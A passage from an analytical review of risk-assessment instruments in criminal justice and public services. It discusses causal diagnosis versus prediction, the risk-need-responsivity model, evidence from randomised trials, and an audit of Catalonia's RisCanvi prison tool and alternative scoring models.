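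When places are scarce, even a good ranking can give one group much more help than another. Moon and Guha compare top-down ranking with giving each category a fixed share of the places. Suppose the top category contains 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the bottom category contains 10 from A and 90 from B. With 150 places, top-down ranking serves 95 per cent of A and 55 per cent of B. With 100 places, it serves 90 per cent of A and 10 per cent of B, so members of A are nine times as likely to get help. If the agency instead reserves 60 per cent of places for the top category and 40 per cent for the bottom, members of A are about 1.4 times as likely to get help, whether there are 150 places or 100.

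The difference under strict ranking may be justified if people in the top category need more help, because reserving places for others takes some from them. But strict ranking also makes errors more harmful when budgets fall. Wisconsin's system ranked white students ahead of equally at-risk non-white students, so schools with time for only a few students would have been the most likely to leave the non-white students out.

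## The proposal to turn risk assessment into a diagnosis of causes

Wisconsin's scores identified students who were likely to need help, but didn't show what help would work. Barabas, Virza and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, find the same fault in criminal justice. They think the long argument over bias in risk scores has distracted people from asking what the scores are for. A court that only predicts crime learns whom it might detain, but not what would make that person less likely to offend. They want risk assessment to diagnose the causes of crime so that someone can treat them.

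The proposal includes decisions before trial, which most researchers treat as pure forecasting. A judge who releases a defendant also sets conditions, and sensible conditions depend on why the defendant might miss court.

### Four generations of instruments

Barabas and colleagues retell a standard history that divides risk assessment instruments into four generations. In the first, which dates from the 1920s, trained professionals assessed offenders against a standard list of topics to work out what treatment might reform them, but nobody checked their judgements statistically. By the 1970s critics considered the method subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had decided that "nothing works" in rehabilitation.

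Developers of second-generation risk assessments replaced judgement with regression. They chose facts that predicted reoffending, whether or not anyone understood why, and preferred static ones such as age and criminal record because these seemed objective. No treatment can change such facts, so a high score could be used to justify locking someone up but not to decide how to help them. Barabas and colleagues associate these scores with the sharp rise in imprisonment since the 1970s. Sentencing guidelines that relied on criminal records were introduced in the same period, so it is hard to say how much the scores contributed.

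In the 1980s developers added dynamic factors such as employment and drug use. They called these criminogenic needs because they believed that the factors contributed to offending and that treatment could change them. Many needs predicted reoffending less well than static facts, but probation officers could try to change them. The fourth generation, in the 1990s, added traits that may affect how someone responds to treatment, such as intelligence, self-esteem and psychological disorders.

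Laufer's *Compounding Injustice* (2019) points out that the sociologist Ernest Burgess developed a statistical tool for predicting parole violations in 1928, decades before the second generation in the standard history. Burgess paid close attention to race and national origin, and a Californian score still used race as one of only four factors in the 1970s. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the early tools to the eugenic belief that an inferior class of people, tainted from birth, commits most crime. This origin doesn't discredit a modern checklist, but it suggests that the idea of risk as a fixed property of a person, which Barabas and colleagues want to replace, is older than the regression models they blame for it.

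### Risk, need and responsivity

Most current instruments follow the risk-need-responsivity model, which prison and probation services use in many countries. Fazel, Hurton and colleagues (2024) explain its three main principles in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*. The risk principle is that services should give the most intensive treatment to the people most likely to reoffend, and much less to those at low risk. The need principle is that they should treat the dynamic factors that contribute to a person's offending. The responsivity principle is that staff should use treatments that change how people think and behave, and adapt them to the individual, for instance by avoiding written exercises for someone who can't read well.

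*Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women* describes a common instrument that applies the model. An assessor marks 43 items as present or absent, and each item present adds one point. Nine items concern education and employment, eight concern criminal history, and eight concern alcohol and drugs. The rest cover family, leisure, companions, attitudes and antisocial patterns of behaviour. A total of 11 to 19 means medium risk.

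Someone with all eight alcohol and drug items and all four items about companions scores 12, and so does someone with all eight criminal history items and all four items about attitudes, although the two people share no scored items. But the instrument also produces a subtotal for each area, and McGuire, Seto and colleagues stress in *Significantly off target* that staff should choose treatment from these subtotals, not from the total.

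Existing instruments already aim at least partly at diagnosis. Barabas and colleagues approve of this aim, but argue that developers still use regression to choose which needs to assess, and that regression can't support diagnosis.

The evidence for the model is in dispute. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 26 meta-analyses, which together pooled at least 450 studies. They found inconsistent support, mostly of poor quality, and criticised researchers for confusing prediction with causation. McGuire and colleagues reply that all 32 pooled results in the review's charts favour the model, and that chance is unlikely to explain 24 of them. They also object that Fazel and colleagues tested the need principle partly by measuring how well instruments predict reoffending, and that one of those instruments contains only static factors. This is a poor test, as McGuire and colleagues say, because accurate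 prediction doesn't show that treating a need would reduce crime. For the same reason, an instrument's accuracy can't be cited as evidence that the needs it measures cause crime.

### A good predictor that is not a cause

Barabas and colleagues take their main example from *Can we avoid reductionism in risk reduction?* (Prins and Reich, 2018). Intensive policing leads to more rearrests. It also makes people resent the police, and assessors record this resentment as an antisocial attitude. The attitude then predicts rearrest even if it does not cause it.

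Suppose a probation service supervises 1,000 people, half of them in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The police rearrest 60 per cent of the people there and 20 per cent of the people elsewhere. In the heavily policed neighbourhoods, 80 per cent of the people supervised have hostile attitudes, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Within each kind of neighbourhood, the police rearrest people with hostile attitudes at the same rate as the others.

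| | Hostile people | Rearrests among them | Other people | Rearrests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy policing | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Light policing | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

A developer who has no data on policing will find that hostile people are almost twice as likely to be rearrested. A regression will weight attitudes heavily, and the pattern will hold up in new data. Yet changing the attitudes of all 500 hostile people would prevent no rearrests, because the police would still rearrest 300 people in the heavily policed neighbourhoods and 100 elsewhere, which is 40 per cent of the total, as before. The probation service may wrongly expect the change to cut the hostile group's rearrest rate from 52 to 28 per cent and prevent 120 rearrests. If the police treated every neighbourhood like the lightly policed ones, the overall rate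 would fall to 20 per cent without any change in attitudes.

A test of accuracy would not expose the mistake. In this example, attitudes alone would predict rearrest with an AUC of about 0.63. Fazel and colleagues found an AUC of 0.64 for actual instruments after excluding studies by the instruments' developers. A factor with no effect on rearrest could therefore score about as well as the instruments that services use.

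The example shows what can go wrong but doesn't show how often it happens. Hostility may well have some effect of its own, for instance if people who argue with officers are more likely to end up in custody. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners, reports that researchers still consider criminogenic thinking a priority for treatment. Predictive accuracy can't show whether they are right. Studies of whether people reoffend less after their needs change provide better evidence, though they don't settle the question either.

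Adding policing to the regression would solve the problem here, because attitudes would then get no weight. But the developer would have to suspect that policing matters and have data on it. Adding covariates can also create new mistakes. If a job keeps someone out of trouble by getting them off drugs, a regression that includes later drug use may attribute the whole benefit to staying off drugs and make the job appear to have no effect. The developer needs to know which facts are causes and which are results before choosing what to include, and can't learn this from the regression itself.

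Regression also misses causes that nearly everyone in the data shares. If almost every defendant grew up in poverty, poverty can't explain why some of them reoffend and others don't, although it may help to explain why they all came before a court. For this reason, Prins and Reich distinguish the causes of crime from the causes of individual differences in crime. A single set of weights can also miss differences between groups. Barabas and colleagues cite research suggesting that one popular instrument reflects how men come to offend and leaves out routes common among women, such as childhood sexual abuse.

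The number of risk factors a person has often seems to matter more than which ones they are. *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context* criticises researchers for counting risk factors without explaining why the count predicts crime. If the factors are mainly signs of a harmful environment, treating them one at a time may achieve little.

More advanced machine learning doesn't remove any of these difficulties, because it searches a wider range of covariates but is still designed to predict well. Some researchers build models that people can understand, but understanding how a model reached a score doesn't explain why a person offends. A prison also couldn't use such a model to work out how many hours of therapy would make a difference.

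### From candidate causes to treatment

Barabas and colleagues would use machine learning only in the first step, to search the records for factors closely associated with reoffending. Researchers would treat these factors as candidate causes and test whether acting on each one changes what people do, preferably through randomised trials. Courts and probation services would then use the interventions that worked. Researchers could also use the trials to learn when to intervene, such as whether therapy does more good early or late in a prison sentence.

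If a trial is impossible or unethical, researchers can match people who received an intervention with similar people who did not. Barabas and colleagues cite a Florida study that found electronic monitoring reduced new crime in every group, but least among violent offenders. A court could use such a result to decide who should wear a monitor. But if officials gave monitors to people who seemed more reliable in ways the records don't show, the monitors would look more effective than they were.

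The search for candidate causes is a weak point in the plan. In the policing example, machine learning would pick out attitudes, and could pick out policing only if the data already included it. A trial would show that treating attitudes didn't work, but not what to try instead. The search would also miss poverty if every defendant was poor. Barabas and colleagues partly make up for this by asking for more qualitative research, such as ethnography, in which researchers observe people's lives at first hand. Researchers who spent time in a heavily policed neighbourhood might notice a cause that is missing from the data.

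They don't provide a sample assessment form, but their argument implies one quite unlike the 43-item checklist. It would list the available kinds of help and estimate the result with and without each of them. For a defendant who might miss court, it could look like this, with invented figures:

| Possible help | Chance of missing court without it | Chance with it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminder | 30% | 24% | Randomised trials |
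| Lift to court | 30% | 27% | Comparison of similar defendants |
| Drug treatment | 30% | Unknown | None for people like this defendant |

The form would still need static facts such as age, because a treatment may work better at some ages than at others. But officials would not add the facts into a total or need to label anyone "high risk". They would choose people by how much the treatment is expected to help them, which can conflict with the risk principle.

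Barabas and colleagues don't explain how to choose among several causes in one person, how strong the evidence must be before a court acts on it, or what a judge should do with a dangerous defendant whom no known treatment helps. They also don't discuss whether a defendant may refuse treatment. A patient can usually decline it, but a court can order a defendant into treatment and punish them for not completing it. A defendant with many diagnosed needs might therefore face more conditions, and more ways to break them, than someone with fewer needs who committed the same offence.

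Laufer also warns that if a court can identify the people who respond well to treatment, it can identify those who seem beyond hope and confine them. He makes this point about the responsivity principle, but better causal evidence could make the problem worse, because an official can argue for prison more persuasively with a well-tested form that shows no effect from any treatment than with a rough score.

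### What an average reveals about one person

A doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with a scan or a blood test, but no such test can show why someone missed court or stole a car. Researchers can only estimate effects for groups. Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, quotes the statistician Paul Holland's distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. A trial can show how drug treatment affects reoffending, which is an effect of a cause. A diagnosis is supposed to explain why a particular person offended, which is a cause of an effect, and the trial doesn't show that.

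Suppose that 40 per cent of the people in a trial's control group reoffend, and 30 per cent of those who had treatment. Let $h$ be the share of people whom treatment would keep from reoffending, and $m$ the share whom it would cause to reoffend. The trial reveals only the difference:

$$h - m = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10.$$

Treatment may have helped 10 people in every 100 and harmed nobody, or helped 40 and harmed 30, and the results would look the same. Researchers can narrow the range by estimating effects separately for smaller groups, such as young men with drug problems, but each group has fewer people, so the estimates are less reliable. The City University of New York's experiment with reminders had 25,000 students and still gave noisy estimates of who would benefit.

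Doctors work within much the same limit. They prescribe many drugs because patients with similar symptoms did better on average, without knowing whether a particular patient will. Such evidence seems good enough for offering help such as a bus pass, since a person who gains nothing from it has lost little. It is a weaker basis for compulsory treatment, and weaker still for telling a court what caused someone's crime.

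### Few trials and few lasting effects

The plan also needs far more experiments than criminal justice has produced. Barabas and colleagues cite a large survey that found only 16 per cent of evaluations in the American system were randomised. Prisons and probation offices often lack the money and staff for trials, and many people object to denying help to vulnerable people in a control group. Barabas and colleagues reply that medicine faced the same objections with lives at stake and developed rules for ethical trials, and that American regulators now expect evidence from such trials before approving a new drug.

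The ethical objection to a trial is weakest when there are too few places for everyone, because some people will go without help anyway. It is much stronger when the treatment is prison or release. McGuire and colleagues add that legal and practical obstacles often prevent researchers from assigning people with serious offences to different services, or to none. The evidence is therefore likely to be best for people accused of minor crimes, as it is for court reminders, and weaker for people accused of serious crimes, where the decisions are hardest.

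More trials might also produce mostly disappointing results. Stevenson, the law professor who studied bail in Kentucky, argues that few interventions in criminal justice have lasting effects when researchers test them properly. She cites a 2006 survey of 122 randomised trials of programmes such as counselling, job training, drug courts and boot camps. Only 29 of the trials, or 24 per cent, found a statistically significant improvement. Many were too small to detect a modest effect, but she points out that this can't fully explain the low share. If the programmes worked and each trial had even a 40 per cent chance of detecting the effect, about 40 per cent of the trials should have found an improvement.

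Early successes often faded when others tried to repeat them. Hawaii's HOPE programme briefly jailed people on probation as soon as they failed a drug test, instead of letting violations build up until a judge sent them to prison for months. The original trial found large reductions in drug use and time behind bars, and at least 160 places adopted the approach. Trials at five other sites, however, found no detectable improvement over ordinary probation. A Minneapolis experiment found that arresting people accused of domestic violence reduced repeat incidents, but only one of six later trials found a significant benefit.

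Stevenson's explanation is that social forces tend to push people back to where they were. She compares people to an orange in a bowl, which rolls back down when someone stops pushing it up the side. A training course may lead to a temporary job, but it doesn't remove whatever made work hard to find. She thinks it is mostly a myth that a small, well-timed intervention can change a whole life.

Stevenson acknowledges exceptions. Several trials have found that summer jobs for teenagers reduce their involvement with the justice system, although the jobs don't seem to raise later earnings. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which the responsivity principle favours, is another possible exception. Even the sceptical review by Fazel and colleagues found support for that principle, though many of the underlying studies were not randomised. The review's pooled estimate implies that if 40 per cent of people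 reoffended after other programmes, about 32 per cent would do so after programmes that followed the principle. Stevenson cites a review of psychological treatment in prisons in which the larger randomised trials found no significant effect, and McGuire and colleagues agree that effects are often smaller in custody. A benefit outside prison seems plausible, though only a modest one.

Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) introduces replies to Stevenson published in the online magazine *Vital City*. Several accept her main finding but dispute what follows from it. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* adds that trials in other social fields are similarly disappointing. *The Case for Optimism* argues that trials have nevertheless made a big difference and that giving them up would be dangerous. *Data In, Garbage Out* recommends humility about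 both social programmes and the power of hard data to test them.

A correct diagnosis is of little use without a treatment, which is a difficulty for Barabas and colleagues. They could reply that the programmes failed because services gave them to everyone, including people who did not have the problem the programme addressed. Suppose a programme lowers reoffending from 40 to 20 per cent for a quarter of its participants and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is only five percentage points, and by the usual formula a trial would need about 2,900 people to have a four in five chance of detecting it. If researchers could identify in advance the people who would benefit, a trial with about 160 of them would be enough.

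Diagnosis might identify people who benefit from some treatments that look useless on average. But researchers would have to guess which quarter of people to test, and if they tried twenty groups, one would probably look promising by chance. Stevenson's evidence suggests that many such findings would not be replicated in the next trial.

Stevenson's findings support the middle step of the plan. Without further trials, courts might have kept adopting HOPE with confidence, and a treatment that a court imposes needs better evidence than one that people can refuse. Stevenson also suggests focusing on interventions with an immediate, direct benefit. A room benefits someone leaving prison even if it doesn't affect their chance of rearrest, and an agency that provides it for that reason doesn't need to diagnose the causes of crime first.

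### Causes outside the person

A form that lists treatments for one person will tend to include only what a probation officer can arrange. It would not list reduced policing, because no court can prescribe that for a single defendant. The form could therefore hide the true cause in the policing example as much as a risk score does, even if every estimate on it came from a good trial. Trials that randomly assign individuals within one district can't reveal this cause either, since everyone in them is subject to the same police force.

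Barabas and colleagues criticise the makers of existing instruments for treating crime as a matter of faulty thinking and poor choices, and they want research on how the justice system itself causes crime. Researchers can randomise places instead of people. Stevenson mentions trials in which cleaning up vacant land and improving street lighting reduced crime, although she notes that nobody has yet repeated them.

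There is some evidence that neighbourhood disadvantage raises reoffending mainly among people whose individual risk is fairly low. Services that follow the risk principle give these people the least attention. The evidence comes from research by Jacobs and Skeem, cited by Han and colleagues, who found a racial gap in rearrests among defendants with low COMPAS scores. The causes of reoffending may also differ from the causes of a person's first contact with the justice system, according to a study summarised by Palo Alto University. A better diagnosis of people already in court may therefore reveal little about how to keep others out of it.

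Large structural causes are the hardest to test. An agency can try a reminder on 500 people before extending it, but Stevenson points out that it can't test a systemic reform in advance, so predictions of its results depend on disputed theories. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* goes further and criticises the search for "root causes" and single chains of cause and effect. That is a fair warning against promising too much, but someone who doubts that crime has a single root cause can still want to know whether heavy policing or a prison sentence raises the rearrest rate.

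Laufer studied one such institutional cause, imprisonment, using court records from Philadelphia. He found evidence that it made later convictions more likely, even after accounting for the facts that usually go into a risk score. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the people judges imprison may differ from those they don't in ways the records don't show. He then used a mathematical model to examine what happens when each decision affects the next.

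His model generalises Pólya's urn, a classic puzzle in which an urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After one red draw, the chance of red rises from a half to two thirds, and after two, to three quarters. If red stands for a decision to imprison, two people with identical chances at the start can end up with very different lives because of one early draw. A risk score calculated at the tenth decision would correctly rate one of them as now much more likely to go to prison, but it would count the effect of earlier decisions as a fact about the person.

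Laufer set out to study how to balance accuracy against transparency, but came to suspect that accurate prediction may be beyond saving as a goal of criminal policy. He therefore goes further than Barabas and colleagues, who in 2018 wanted to keep risk assessment but change its purpose. Barabas later moved in a similar direction. *Studying Up* (2020), which Barabas wrote with other co-authors, urges data scientists to study the powerful institutions that judge defendants instead of building more models of the defendants.

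### From criminal courts to public decisions in general

Liu, Raji and a large group of co-authors extend the idea well beyond criminal justice, in the papers from 2025 and 2026 that supplied several of the definitions used earlier. They study hospitals, schools, job centres and homelessness services as well as courts, and argue that an agency that introduces a prediction is changing its policy, whatever it thinks it is doing. Raji and colleagues describe the path from records to results as a chain:

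$$X \to R \to \hat{Y} \to D \to Y.$$

The chain includes the covariates $X$, the score $R$, the label $\hat{Y}$ that staff see (such as "high risk"), the decision $D$ and the outcome $Y$. The variable $Z$ represents the policy of using the tool at all. Changing $Z$ can change which labels staff see, what choices they have and how free they are to disagree.

Researchers usually study only part of this chain. ProPublica compared COMPAS scores ($R$) with rearrests ($Y$) but did not examine whether the scores changed any judge's decision. Studies of lenient and strict judges examine how $D$ affects $Y$, often without any score. The Dane County trial varied $Z$ and followed both the decisions and the outcomes. Raji and colleagues think this should become normal practice.

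In homelessness services, for example, many American communities rank people with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which aims to measure how likely someone is to become homeless again within two years without extra help. According to Raji and colleagues, communities adopted it widely after the federal government required them to have a formal way to set priorities, although the resources to test the questionnaire widely had never been available. Communities that adopted it put the most vulnerable people ahead of those who would benefit most from housing, without necessarily discussing that choice.

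Raji and colleagues are less hostile to prediction than Barabas and colleagues, and accept that it is enough for some decisions. They suggest that an agency might do more good by redesigning its help, or offering it to everyone, than by choosing recipients more carefully. Liu and colleagues add that the agency should count the full cost of buying and running a model, since the money could be spent on something else.

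This broader approach avoids some of the trouble with individual diagnosis, because an agency can test whether a whole programme works without knowing why each person needed it. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advisers who used student data to decide when to step in raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. Liu and colleagues credit this gain to the advising programme as a whole, so the result doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

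They also describe a large trial of a tool much closer to what Barabas and colleagues proposed. The tool estimated which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. Researchers randomly chose which caseworkers could see its suggestions, and those who could largely ignored them.

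## RisCanvi: a prison assessment that scores both risk and needs

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used RisCanvi to assess prisoners since 2009. Staff record each prisoner's needs and criminal history, and use the results both to plan treatment and to advise on release. If adding needs to a risk score were enough to make it a diagnostic instrument, RisCanvi should be one.

### Forty-three factors and three levels

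*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) lists RisCanvi's 43 factors. Twenty are static, such as a person's age at their first crime, the number of victims injured and crime in the family they grew up in. The other 23 are dynamic, such as drug and alcohol abuse, level of education, criminal friends, hostility, lack of money and no workable plans for the future.

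RisCanvi classifies some factors in surprising ways. It treats employment problems and severe mental disorder as static, although people do find jobs and recover. It treats the distance between a prisoner's home and the prison as dynamic, although the prison service has more power to change that than the prisoner does.

The tool combines factors by logistic regression:

$$P(\text{reoffends}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

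Each $x$ is a factor and each $w$ is its weight, derived from past cases. Two thresholds divide the result into low, medium and high risk. The developers chose the factors in 2009 from more than 100 candidates by testing which ones were statistically associated with outcomes such as reoffending and by asking experts. Barabas and colleagues object to this way of choosing needs because a factor can be associated with reoffending without causing it.

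Social workers, psychologists and lawyers in the prisons consider the risk level when they evaluate a prisoner. Their evaluations inform decisions about parole, rehabilitation programmes and how restrictive the prisoner's conditions should be. Staff can lower a score if they give reasons. But Singh and Castillo mention press reports of prosecutors who opposed parole by citing the original high score that staff had since lowered. The Wisconsin warnings about COMPAS have the same weakness, since an instruction to one group of officials doesn't control how others use the score.

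### The external audit

A justice department official confirmed to AlgorithmWatch that nobody outside the administration had audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). In El Periódico (2021), Gemma Galdón, founder of the auditing firm Eticas, argued that RisCanvi could overstate the danger posed by prisoners from disadvantaged groups and so help keep them in prison. Eticas later published its own audit, but Euronews (2024) reported the objection that this audit relied on data from 2015, before the algorithm changed substantially.

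The department commissioned an audit with access to its records, and Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) reports the results. RisCanvi has a short screening version and a full version, and each scores the risk of five outcomes. In the error rates below, only a high score counts as a prediction that the outcome will happen.

| Outcome | AUC, screening | AUC, full version | False positive rate, full version | Share of cases missed, full version |
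|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.85 | 0.80 | 12% | 51% |
| Violence in prison | 0.76 | 0.75 | 21% | 44% |
| Breaking the terms of the sentence | 0.57 | 0.64 | 24% | 56% |
| Any reoffending | 0.68 | 0.65 | 6% | 81% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 0.68 | 10% | 72% |

The full version gave a high score to few people who did not reoffend, but it missed four out of five of those who did. Dribia attributes this to thresholds that prioritise avoiding false alarms, and advises the department to have experts reconsider them.

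The full version also ranked people by their risk of reoffending no better than the screening version did. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a high screening result can lead to a full assessment, so people who get the full assessment may be more alike and harder to rank. Still, the audit gives little reason to think that recording needs in detail improves the forecast, so the case for recording them has to depend on how staff use the information.

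Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version made more mistakes about foreigners' risk of reoffending, and underestimated the risk of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. The justice department has since told the newspaper Ara that the audit found a "robust predictive capacity". That description fits the figures for self-harm and violence in prison better than the 0.65 for reoffending. The audit gives higher figures for COMPAS (0.7) and for OASys (about 0.75), the assessment system used by prisons and probation in England and Wales.

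The finding that the software had no documentation has received less notice but bears more directly on legitimacy. Without documentation, the department had to rely on one consultant at an outside supplier to answer any question about the code or make any change to it. Such a department would struggle to understand the tool, let alone explain it to the public, as Lazar requires. Dribia recommended publishing the code and the anonymised data.

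### Learning from 17,542 releases

RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years of release. Spanish trials can take so long that a released prisoner goes back to prison for something they did before their first sentence. Because this isn't reoffending, staff label past cases by hand, but they do so irregularly.

Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program that checks whether a person returned to prison for a crime committed after release. Researchers at the justice department checked samples of its labels and explained the mistakes, and the two sides repeated this until no mistakes remained. The program then reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. Singh and Castillo also ran it on later years, which produced a dataset of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as were used to build RisCanvi.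 This target is stricter than the arrests that COMPAS predicts because it requires a return to prison, but it still leaves out crimes the police never solve.

Overall, 39 per cent of these people returned. The rate was 50 per cent for those under 30 and 36 per cent for those aged 30 or over. It was 42 per cent for foreigners and 37 per cent for Spanish nationals.

The researchers then built new models from the same 43 factors. Most were simple points systems with whole-number weights. They also tried CatBoost, a more complex machine learning method that Dribia had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. They tested all of them on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29 per cent returned to prison. Their error rates imply these results for every 1,000 people released:

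| Model | Returned, rated high risk | Returned, missed | Did not return, rated high risk | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 46 | 244 | 37 | 55% |
| CatBoost | 255 | 35 | 331 | 71% |
| Simple points system | 241 | 49 | 305 | 70% |
| Lowest score from 78 points systems | 200 | 90 | 197 | 71% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: how many of the people who returned to prison were rated high risk, and how many of those who did not return were not rated high risk. The new models do much better than RisCanvi on this measure, but not on plain accuracy. RisCanvi classified 71.5 per cent of people correctly, and the best new model 71.2 per cent. Rating nobody high risk would have been correct for 71 per cent.

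So part of the improvement comes from calling far more people high risk, which the department could also do by lowering its threshold. Even the most lenient of the new options would wrongly label about 197 people in every 1,000, compared with 37 now. A reader who worries most about prisoners losing parole for crimes they would never commit could reasonably prefer the old tool. (The comparison also divides people into only two groups, so it can't show what difference RisCanvi's medium level makes.)

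The evidence on error gaps favours the new models more clearly. RisCanvi's false positive rates differed by up to 7.5 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and its miss rates differed by up to 15. For the simple points system, the largest gaps were 2.5 and 5.9 points. The simple system also matched CatBoost's balanced accuracy, which undermines the case for a model that prisoners and staff would find harder to follow.

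### When equally good models disagree

Suppose two points systems each classify 70 per cent of prisoners correctly. One gives most weight to drug abuse, and the other to criminal friends. A prisoner who abuses drugs but has no criminal friends is high risk on the first and low risk on the second. Statisticians use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models with about the same accuracy make different predictions about the same person.

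When two models predict equally well but disagree about a prisoner, choosing between them invites a charge of arbitrariness that accuracy can't answer. If the prison uses the model that rates the prisoner high risk, it can't truthfully justify the rating by saying that this model predicts best, because the other predicts just as well and would have cleared the prisoner. Even if the prison applies its model with perfect consistency, its choice of model was arbitrary. This is awkward for defenders of predictive optimisation, because accuracy was supposed to justify the rule.

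Accuracy alone doesn't determine how common such cases are. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about someone, the share of pairs of models that agree about that person is

$$1 - \frac{r(K-r)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

Ten models that are each wrong about 30 per cent of people always agree if they are all wrong about the same people. If the errors are spread so that exactly three models are wrong about each person, 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree about that person, and agreement falls to 53 per cent. Singh and Castillo prove that this even spread gives the lowest possible agreement.

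They then collected 78 points systems that performed almost equally well on past releases and had similarly small gaps between groups. The systems' weights varied widely, but two systems picked at random agreed on 91 per cent of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold. Earlier studies using COMPAS data found much more disagreement, possibly because the Catalan models had to meet extra conditions, which exclude many otherwise accurate formulas.

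This makes the charge of arbitrariness less serious in Catalonia than it could be in theory, but doesn't remove it. For more than 500 of the 1,881 people, at least one of the 78 systems would have changed the label. The 78 are also only the systems that the search found, so another good model might give a different label to someone on whom all 78 agree.

### The lowest score among the good models

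When the models disagree, the authorities could average their scores or pick one model at random for each prisoner. An average is harder to explain, and people tend to dislike random selection. Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the good models produces. A prisoner then counts as high risk only if all of those models give a high-risk score.

They base this on the legal principle that a court should resolve doubt in favour of the accused. A prisoner usually can't see the formula, let alone build a rival one and show that it is just as accurate. The lowest-score rule automatically gives the prisoner the result of that appeal. Each score still comes from a single points system that staff can write out on paper.

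In the test, the rule wrongly labelled about a third fewer people than a single points system did, but missed nearly twice as many of those who returned. It did well overall partly because most people don't return to prison. Another reason is that returning was much more common in the training data than it really is, and taking the lowest score partly offset this. To use recent cases, the researchers had added 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had already gone back to prison, but they couldn't add those who had stayed out because five years had not yet passed. Any agency that updates its model with recent releases will face the same problem.

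One difficulty with the rule is that it assesses different prisoners by different formulas. Another is that it becomes more lenient as the collection of models grows, because an extra model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it. The people who choose how many models to include, and how close to the best they must be, therefore also set how lenient the rule is.

The rule also assumes that a high score is bad for the person who gets it, which is usually true in a parole hearing. But prisons that follow the risk-need-responsivity model reserve their most intensive treatment for people at high risk, so a prisoner who gets the lowest available score may get less help. Singh and Castillo recommend the rule only for punitive decisions. RisCanvi is used for both punitive and treatment decisions, and if a low score would help the prisoner in one and a high score in the other, no single score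 can favour the prisoner in both.

### A score that must fall with progress

RisCanvi doesn't guarantee the lower score that a prisoner might expect after quitting drugs and finishing school, because a regression can give any factor any weight. The new models code every factor so that a higher value is worse, and they allow no negative weights. This ensures that progress never raises a score, but progress on a factor with a weight of zero doesn't lower the score either.

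The designers chose this rule rather than deriving it from data about crime. Suppose past records showed that prisoners who gained qualifications returned to prison slightly more often, perhaps because those with time to study were serving long sentences. An ordinary regression could then raise the score of someone who studied, but the rule would prevent the new models from doing so. There is a good argument for overruling the data here, since it is unfair to tell people to study and then count it against them, and prisoners are less likely to study if it delays their release.

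But the formula would lower the score even if studying had no effect on what people do after release, so the fall is not evidence of successful rehabilitation. Citing Barabas and colleagues, Singh and Castillo argue that RisCanvi should not drive rehabilitation at all, and that prisons need separate models to identify which interventions would reduce a person's risk. Their argument implies that RisCanvi is not a diagnostic tool, even with its 23 dynamic factors and the improvements they made to it.

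### What would show that a need is a cause

To show that a need such as drug abuse causes reoffending, researchers would have to establish that the need was present before the new crime, that it can change, and that changing it changes the chance of a new crime.

The Catalan data satisfy the first condition, because staff usually carry out the last assessment six to nine months before release. They satisfy the second for some dynamic factors and provide almost no evidence on the third. The new models were trained on one assessment per release, so they compare people who have a need with people who don't. The example of heavy policing and hostile attitudes showed how misleading that comparison can be, and RisCanvi's factors include both "hostility" and "pro-criminal attitudes".

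Repeated assessments are better evidence, because researchers can see whether people whose needs diminish go on to reoffend less. In 2013, Brenda Vose, Paula Smith and Francis Cullen used the LSI-R, a version of the Level of Service Inventory, and found that people who improved between assessments reoffended less. Philip Howard and Louise Dixon found the same for violent reoffending that year, using OASys. These results count against the view that dynamic factors are really fixed traits.

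They still don't show that the improvement caused the difference. Suppose 30 of 100 prisoners who stop using drugs reoffend, compared with 50 of 100 who continue. Stopping may have kept 20 people from reoffending. But it may also be that most of those who stopped had a partner waiting at home, who both persuaded them to stop and kept them out of trouble. In that case, a treatment that ended drug use among the other 100 might not prevent any reoffending.

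Even this kind of study would be difficult in Catalonia. Staff are supposed to reassess every prisoner every six months, but Singh and Castillo found that the gaps were longer for most people and that assessments were reliably complete only towards the end of a sentence. To diagnose needs, an institution has to measure them more than once, and after some fifteen years of use, RisCanvi's records are too patchy to follow most prisoners' progress.

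A randomised trial of drug treatment would give stronger evidence. If the treated group used fewer drugs and committed fewer crimes than the control group, the treatment worked. Reduced drug use might still not explain the fall in crime, since a programme that gets people off drugs may also find them somewhere to live. A prison can decide to offer the treatment without settling this, but the question matters a good deal if a court wants to hold someone longer because they still have the need.

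### A swapped formula in the Netherlands

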